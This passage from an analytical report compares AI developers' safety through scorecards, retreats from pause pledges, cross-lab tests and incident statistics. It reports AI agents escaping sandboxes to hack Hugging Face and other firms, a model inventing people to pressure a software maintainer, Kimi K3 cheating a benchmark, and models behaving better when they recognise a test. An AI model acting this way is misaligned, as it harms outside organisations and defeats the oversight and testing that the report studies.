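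Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in this assessment but well behind it in the Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their assessment's narrower scope. Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's used more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index also counts research, testing and other conduct, where Google DeepMind does better.

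Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on the website AI Lab Watch, giving Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. The leader varied by category. On planning for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. On sharing information about risks, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13%.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Like the AI Safety Index, it rated xAI poorly. xAI's 14 out of 100 was among the lowest scores in the Transparency Index's history, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The Transparency Index is a weaker check on safety because it also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact, and a company can be open about poor safeguards. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the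 transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI and Google submitted reports on their own models, but Stanford's researchers had to prepare Anthropic's. Anthropic did answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, so a company may be more willing to help one rater than another.

These scorecards are only partly independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The Future of Life Institute took its Safety Frameworks indicators and the evidence behind them from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research in its Existential Safety domain. Its reviewers did their own grading, so they could have disagreed with SaferAI about what the evidence meant. But if SaferAI overlooked a weakness in a framework, the reviewers may well have overlooked it too. All the raters also depend on the same companies' documents. Someone who has seen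 one scorecard should therefore become only slightly more confident in its leader after seeing a second that ranks the same company first.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

Outsiders can also compare what a developer promised with what it later did. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, information sharing and the protection of model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company, two researchers independently checked whether its own public disclosures showed that it had met each indicator by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 initial scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

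OpenAI came first with 25 indicators met (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24 (80.0%), Google with 23 (76.7%) and Microsoft with 22 (73.3%). The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, so a difference of one indicator is too small to rank one company above another.

Some points were also easier to earn than others. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such products. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to market them.

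Companies did far worse on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 66.7%. The paper reports the average as 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure cannot be right, because if eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most 66.7%, the average could be at most 20.8%.

Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had documented what they promised, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. A company might keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping thieves. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have taken the same steps without them. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both this study and the Transparency Index. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*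 that Klyman took a job at Google after they had finalised that index's scores.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Outsiders can easily check whether they did. Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve companies they scored had kept the promise, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. This check can identify companies that published nothing, but it cannot distinguish Anthropic from its main rivals, which also published frameworks.

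The table compares five American developers on three of these scorecards.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2025 | White House promises, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | did not sign |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all the scorecards, but not always in the same order. This is fairly good evidence that both publish stronger policies than Meta or xAI, but little evidence that either handles dangerous capabilities more safely than the other.

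### The retreat from pledges to pause

A promise to stop developing a model would be very expensive to keep, so keeping one would be much stronger evidence than publishing a document. Anthropic made such a promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

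Anthropic's own record of changes shows how it revised the policy over the next two and a half years:

- **October 2024:** A model that could copy itself and operate autonomously would no longer trigger stronger protections automatically. Anthropic would instead run further tests and speed up its preparation of those protections.
- **March 2025:** Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.
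- **May 2025:** It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security, ASL-3, had to withstand.
- **February 2026:** It rewrote the whole policy and removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. In May 2025 it argued that the weapons threats it was guarding against involved many people using an unprotected model, and that these people were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. This argument may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the promise in the same month that the promise came due, when it put the ASL-3 protections into effect.

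Anthropic defended the 2026 rewrite mainly by citing the danger of pausing alone. In its announcement, it added that tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said the political climate had turned against regulation and one company could not provide the strongest protections by itself. It could have kept the old structure by defining the later safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

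The current policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

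Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when stopping would hurt the company most and when the public would most want to know what it would do. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but this leaves the decision to the company. Both commitments also depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

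Other developers have taken similar steps. Google DeepMind's third framework allows it to defend a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues did not find this provision in the second framework. The company also removed its numerical threshold for dangerous acceleration of AI research, which had been about twice the 2020–2024 rate. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also retreated. They said OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

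In the companies' defence, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has argued that a fixed threshold could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. The danger is that companies lower their standards one after another. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can weaken its own by saying that its model adds little risk, and a third can then compare itself with both.

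The calls for a general pause in 2026 don't fill this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or stop, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that these proposals would take effect only if developers in several countries stopped together, and that no company has offered to stop first.

Opinions differ on whether Anthropic broke its promise or legitimately changed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers regard the rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic had always said that the policy would change, and it explained the new version at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. This candour counts in Anthropic's favour, but its lead over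 its rivals in willingness to stop has shrunk.

### An alleged breach by xAI

Changing a framework is different from failing to follow the version in force. Stelling and colleagues allege that xAI failed to follow its framework when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card). In that framework, xAI had committed to sharing the results of its tests. They say xAI did not reply to them.

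They also note that Grok 4 scored above the hacking-test thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published the following month, had no such thresholds. Exceeding a draft threshold does not breach a final policy, but outsiders learn little from a company's remaining limits if it can delete one shortly after passing it.

Outsiders could spot the missing model card because the promise was specific. Most promises in these frameworks are much harder to check. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that says it "may consider" a pause does not break a promise if it never pauses. So the lack of proven breaches at other companies is weak evidence that they keep their promises.

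Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

### Whether kept promises predict conduct when the stakes rise

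Outsiders learn most from a kept promise when the company had to sacrifice something to keep it. Suppose 95% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones would keep a promise to publish a framework. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so an outsider who thought a company was 50% likely to be careful would move only to 53% after seeing it keep the promise. If 60% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones would honour a pledge to pause, the ratio is 6, and the same outsider would move to 86%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all kept a promise to publish a framework, but none of these studies records any of them honouring a pledge to pause.

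Anthropic's account of its own policy supports this distinction. The company says that the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests, and that it put the ASL-3 protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that this may not be possible at higher levels. Anthropic kept a demanding promise while doing so was manageable, and withdrew a more demanding one before it had to carry out the difficult part. Its record is good evidence that it will make moderate sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a pause meant losing its place among the leading developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not shown what they would do either.

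Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it expected large losses, which is better evidence on this point than any scorecard. But the company was giving up one customer's business, while a pause could threaten its position with all its customers.

### Whether scorecards penalise companies that promise more

Companies earn their scores mostly by making promises. Stelling and colleagues take frameworks at face value and acknowledge that they may overrate a company that promises a lot and does little. A company with less capable models can also make ambitious promises more easily, because it is less likely to have to act on them. G42, an Emirati company outside the leading group, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

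A company's grade can rise even after it withdraws a promise. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ in December to B- in July, although one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have given Anthropic credit for other improvements, such as the new risk reports, but the published averages don't show how much the retreat counted against it.

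Developers that make ambitious promises expose themselves to criticism and fines. Journalists can report that a company backed away from a promise only if it made one, and a regulator can fine a developer only for violating what it wrote down. Disclosure carries a similar risk. OpenAI was the only company to say how the timing of its outside testing related to internal use. It disclosed that some testers finished only after staff were already using a model widely, and the reviewers urged it to assess risks earlier. Companies that said nothing about the timing received no such criticism, though they may do the same thing.

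Together, these incentives encourage companies to publish long frameworks full of flexible language. Counting broken promises would make this worse. A company that keeps 16 of 20 promises has a lower percentage than one that keeps all four of its easy promises, even though it has done more. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by holding every company to the same eight commitments. For pledges to pause, raters could likewise ask every developer what test result would make it stop, whether a competitor's conduct would change the answer, and who outside the company could check.

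## Running the same tests on rival developers' models

By giving two developers' models the same test, an outsider can compare how the models behave without relying on either company's account of its own results. This is the most direct check on the parts of a comparative safety claim that concern a model and its safeguards, and more direct than scorecards, which mostly compare what developers write.

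### What testers must hold equal

A fair comparison tests the versions that customers get at the time, and gives each model the same tools and the same amount of skilled effort. Otherwise, if a tester gets round Company A's safeguards in 2 hours and Company B's in 20, B's may look stronger only because the tester attacked an old version of A's model, or knew A's products well and B's hardly at all. Effort is hard to equalise in practice, because outside reviewers sometimes get less than a week with a model before its release and sometimes more than 20 working days.

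A model with tools for running programs or searching the web can do things that the same model can't do in a chat window. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* recorded in August 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached the internet from a supposedly closed test environment through a configuration error. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model found a benchmark's answers online. If one model can look up the answers and its rival can't, the difference in their scores mostly reflects internet access. According to Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, Frontier Security, which revealed the escape, recommended that testers block network access by default and check the record of commands and traffic instead of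 trusting the final score.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, which is close to what a thief would get by stealing the weights, while a test with them on measures what a customer could get out of the product. Anthropic said Fable 5 had better safeguards than earlier models but posed comparable risk, so checking that statement would require both tests, on Fable 5 and on its rivals.

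### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT. Anthropic tested those four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, so the results mainly reflect how each company trained its models.

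The table gives OpenAI's main findings. Scheming here means covertly working against the wishes of the people in charge of the model.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Following a developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini scored higher than the Claude models |
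| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning enabled and o4-mini did worse |
| Avoiding false statements | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but made more errors |

Anthropic's tests also produced mixed results. According to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most of what Anthropic measured, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, particularly in cooperating with harmful requests. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

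Each company published results in which the other's models beat its own. A company has no commercial reason to invent such results, so they deserve more trust than a favourable result in its own system card. But the two companies' results don't show that either one trains its models more carefully in general, because they varied among models from the same developer. In Anthropic's tests, one OpenAI model did better than Claude Opus 4 and three did worse than comparable Claude models. OpenAI's scheming tests gave different results for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic released together. A customer could still use these results to choose a model.

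OpenAI warned that it was not attempting exact, "apples-to-apples comparisons", and its report explains why several of the scores are hard to compare. In the test of conflicting instructions, for example, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had written while attacking OpenAI's own models. This favoured Claude, because nobody had looked for its weaknesses. A fairer test would give attackers equal time to tailor their attacks to each model.

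The automatic grader for the jailbreak tests often counted a polite redirection as a failure when a blunt refusal would have passed. OpenAI found such errors for every model, but more for the Claude models. After reading a large sample of answers by hand, its researchers concluded that the errors accounted for most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models. They also chose the questions to cover what OpenAI's policies forbid, so a developer with different rules could lose points for following its own.

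The 70% refusal rate points to another difficulty. A model that refuses every request never helps an attacker, but it is useless. Because a developer could score better by blocking harmless requests too, testers comparing safeguards should also report how many of those each product blocks.

The models in this exercise are now old, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published the results in August 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported that Anthropic's researchers called the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature". Each company also chose its own tests, and both would have to agree to repeat the exercise. OpenAI suggested that independent bodies, including the British and American government institutes, could help by standardising the methods.

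### Government tests and the effort that safeguards withstand

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). They ran K3 and other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

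Two governments ran this comparison, and neither sells a competing model. But it measured capability, so a low score means Moonshot had fewer dangerous capabilities to guard and doesn't show how well Moonshot guarded them. The US models were unnamed, so nobody can use their average score to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

To compare safeguards, the institutes could report how many hours of skilled work it takes to find a universal jailbreak in each named developer's product. Developers sometimes report hours for their own models, as Anthropic did when it said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours on one company's model and find nothing. If successes come at a steady rate, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. If another team spends 300 hours on a rival's model and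 also finds nothing, it can rule out only rates above one per 100 hours with the same confidence. The rival's safeguards may be as strong or stronger, but 300 hours of testing is too little to tell.

Comparing products by how many hours attackers need to break their safeguards requires attackers of similar skill, preferably the same team. The order in which they attack the products also needs to vary, so that practice doesn't always help them against the same one. The institutes would not have to publish any attack methods.

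### How many attempts a comparison needs

Testers can also count how often a safeguard fails. Suppose Company A's safeguards fail in 1% of attempts and Company B's in 0.5%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference if none exists. The number of attempts needed on each company's model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

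where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here the square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, and the divisor is 0.005² = 0.000025. The answer is about 4,700 attempts per developer, which would produce about 47 failures for A and 23 or 24 for B. With only 1,000 attempts each, the tester would expect 10 failures against 5, and would have about a 25% chance of detecting the difference.

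Rarer failures need far more attempts, even when one company is still twice as safe as the other.

| Failure rates | Attempts needed per developer |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |

The attempts have to be independent. OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 questions with roughly 20 variations of each, for about 1,200 attempts per model. A model that answers one version of a question is more likely to answer the others, so these attempts provide less information than 1,200 independent ones. If the correlation between versions of the same question were 0.2, they would provide only as much information as about 250 independent attempts. To match 4,700 independent attempts, a tester would then need more than 1,100 questions with 20 variations each.

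A larger sample can't correct a biased grader. Suppose the safeguards of developers A and B both fail 0.5% of the time, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of A's safe answers as failures and none of B's. A would appear to fail about 1.5% of the time, three times as often as B, and running more attempts would make the tester more confident in that wrong result.

Even a real difference in failure rates may not matter much in practice. An attacker would need 100 attempts on average to get past model A and 200 to get past model B, and a computer can make 200 attempts quickly. The difference matters more if the company notices attackers and closes their accounts. An attacker who gets only 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of success against model A and a 5% chance against model B. A customer therefore can't tell from a test of the model alone how much protection the lower failure rate provides,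 because that also depends on the company's monitoring.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and what public weights allow

Outsiders have more freedom to test an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published its weights in early November. The company said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills. It aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

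Moonshot used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to measure the effect. Constantin reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival, solved 85.7%, according to Moonshot.

On these figures, the cuts lowered the model's hacking score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. Its score is 47.7 points higher than K3's, and without the cuts it would have been 57.2 points higher, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain. The rest probably came from the model's general improvement at coding, which would limit how much any developer can achieve by removing hacking data alone.

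*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers before the weights were released. Outsiders can now run their own tests on the model as often as they like, without asking Moonshot's permission or letting it edit their reports. They can give it the same tools as another open model, and the version they test will never change. They can also measure how much retraining it takes to restore the missing skills, which matters because any attacker with enough computing power could try the same thing.

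Moonshot's main claim is still hard to confirm. An outsider could check the 81% figure if Moonshot shared its test, but would need the uncut version of the model to check the 90.5% figure. No one can work out from the weights exactly which training material Moonshot left out. Moonshot could support its claim without publishing the more dangerous version by letting a government institute test both versions privately.

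Publishing the weights also gives up protections. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it for what. Moonshot can do these things on its own service, but not for copies that other people run. If someone finds a serious weakness in those copies, Moonshot can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the AI Security Institute has warned that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

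Moonshot argues that open models can improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This benefit is real, but attackers can use the models to look for the same flaws. Whether defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly they fix the flaws they find.

The cuts are some evidence that Moonshot is careful, since they made the model worse at something that customers in security work would pay for. But a careless developer might have made the same cuts if it expected new regulation. In the week before the announcement, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot probably trained the model before the proposal appeared, but it may have expected new rules.

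Comparative safety claims tend to combine how easily outsiders can examine a model with how strong its safeguards are. Outsiders can check far more about Kimi K3.1 Pro than about Fable 5, but Anthropic can still change Fable 5's filters or withdraw the model. Developers shouldn't get credit for strong safeguards just because their models are easy to examine, or for safeguards that no outsider has been able to test.

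### What tests of a finished model miss

Some of the dangers arise before there is a finished model to test. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that testing only the final version of a model can't provide a meaningful safety assessment. It points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Apollo cites a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

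Testing earlier would help with this. The British institute, UK AISI, has proposed testing whenever a model in training overtakes the previous best, and again after release if the developer adds new tools or outside advances make the model more capable. For a fair comparison, each developer would then have to give testers access at the same stage, which is harder to arrange than buying two accounts on the same day.

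Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because if they behave better when they suspect a test, testers will underestimate how often they misbehave in normal use. Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that the measured rate of test awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This indicates that the awareness itself affects how the models act, which a correlation alone would not show.

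A comparison can make the less safe model look safer if that model is better at recognising tests. Suppose Model A recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the rest, so its measured rate is 1%. Model B never recognises a test and misbehaves 1.2% of the time in both tests and normal use. A therefore scores better, but misbehaves more in normal use (2% against 1.2%). More capable models may well be better at telling tests from real work, so this error could favour the leading developers. The error matters less for tests of filters, since a filter that blocks a particular request from a tester will usually block the same request from a criminal.

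Apollo's remaining objection is that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester with an ordinary account can't see whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September, makes the same criticism of outside tests and recommends giving evaluators access close to that of employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluations.

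The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, takes a more favourable view of outside assessment. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessors can confirm a developer's own results, test its conclusions with different methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. It also says that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in the original set-up or scores that change with small differences in wording.

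Besides attacking a finished product, an assessor could check whether a developer's test results justify releasing a model, which answers part of Apollo's objection about procedures. But under the Forum's approach, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how closely they may look. That may be enough to improve one company's safety work, but it is less suitable for comparing rivals, since a company could invite close scrutiny only where it is strong.

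The Forum acknowledges that assessors have no agreed technical standards, so they design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Standards could make tests of models and filters comparable, but they would not reveal gaps like Anthropic's unfiltered exchanges with contractors.

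## What incident records can and cannot compare

Incidents can expose failures that no tester was looking for. In 2026, models from several developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. These cases are mostly relevant to the parts of a comparative safety claim about how models behave in internal use and how the company responds when something goes wrong.

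### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model used only internally. It ran both as agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own with software tools. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they got both. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

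Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents.

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one, Claude reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it broke into a company's web application. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the Claude models did not have to break out of it. In August,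 while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case from January.

The UK AI Security Institute found a case in its own hacking test, for which it had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in nine of those runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

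Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test, according to DHInsights. Google made a similar disclosure in September, involving three companies (The Indian Express, 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

The table compares the cases with the fullest public timelines.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it | Public disclosure | Outside inquiry |
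|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic, on July 24 | July 30 | METR, by agreement |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | September | METR, by agreement |
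| UK test of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 25–28 | UK AISI, on July 28 | August 4 | UK AISI and Anthropic each analysed it; UK AISI also planned a METR review |

### Why counts mislead

Anthropic disclosed four incidents and OpenAI disclosed one large one. That doesn't show that OpenAI's models misbehave less, because the number of incidents the public sees depends on how many the developer finds and reports:

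observed incidents = true incidents × share that the developer detects and discloses

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and discloses 80% of them, so the public sees 8. Another has 20 and discloses 20%, so the public sees 4. The second developer looks twice as safe even though it had twice as many incidents. This could happen without deliberate concealment. If the second developer detects only a quarter of its incidents and discloses 80% of those, the public still sees 4.

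Anthropic's record shows that a developer can easily miss incidents even when looking for them. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three of the four cases now known. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but the scan was not an independent check. Anthropic already knew about the four cases when it designed the scan, and it used Claude to review the transcripts that the first stage flagged. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, the scan could have missed it.

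The amount of outside testing a model gets also affects its incident count. Mythos 5 has the worst record in the UK case partly because the institute ran it 43 times with its filters off, and few models have been tested this way. Anthropic later withheld a newer model from the institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Whatever the reason, the institute can't record incidents with a model it doesn't test.

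Counts also depend on what the counter treats as one incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, lists the UK case as a single incident, but the institute counted 19 separate actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's own tests look worse than OpenAI's if outsiders count incidents, with four incidents to one, but OpenAI looks far worse if they count the agents that attacked someone, with about 700 at Hugging Face compared with seven runs across all four of Anthropic's incidents.

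### What small numbers can show

Even if outsiders could fix all these problems, and two developers ran the same number of equally risky tests, four incidents against one would be weak evidence that their underlying incident rates differ. If the rates were equal, each of the five incidents would be equally likely to belong to either developer, like five tosses of a fair coin. Of the 32 possible sequences, 12 give a split of four to one or five to nil in either direction. So the two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the rates are equal, is 12/32, or 0.375. Even five to nil would give 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

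If one developer's true incident rate were twice the other's, outsiders would need about 70 incidents between the two to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than anyone should want to wait for.

The UK case is better suited to comparison because the institute reported how many times it ran each model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If only four of the nine Mythos runs would have involved unsanctioned action without help from earlier ones, the comparison would be 4 of 43 against 1 of 35, and that probability would rise to about 37%. The institute had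 also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. A fair comparison would need each model to have had a similar share of those runs.

Catastrophes are much rarer, so outsiders can learn even less about them from the record. If a developer's models cause catastrophes at a steady rate of r per year, the probability of none in three years is e^(−3r), which falls to 5% when r is about 1. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. To show that the rate is below one in a hundred years, outsiders would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take about 33 years to accumulate them, and the result would apply only to the industry's average rate, so outsiders still couldn't tell which company was safest.

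### Near misses in aviation

Airlines have a similar problem, because fatal crashes are too rare to show which practices are dangerous. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The US aviation regulator pays for the system, but NASA runs it so that people don't have to report to the body that can punish them. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

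Voluntary incident reports work well for finding hazards. If several crews report nearly landing on the same wrong runway, the airport can change its lights or signs before anyone dies. But NASA warns users that the reports can't show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them. The reports are also anonymous, which encourages people to send them but makes it impossible to rank airlines.

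The events of July suggest that AI developers could benefit from such a system. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published what went wrong, and it urged other laboratories to search theirs. OpenAI therefore deserves some of the credit for Anthropic's discovery. Protecting developers who report near misses would probably produce more of these warnings, but the public would have to accept that it couldn't use them to compare companies.

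Accident rates in aviation can be compared because the number of flights is also recorded. The equivalent for AI would be the number of test runs, the number that could reach the internet, and the share that someone checked afterwards. Anthropic has published some of these figures for its own searches. Outsiders would need these figures from every developer, calculated in the same way.

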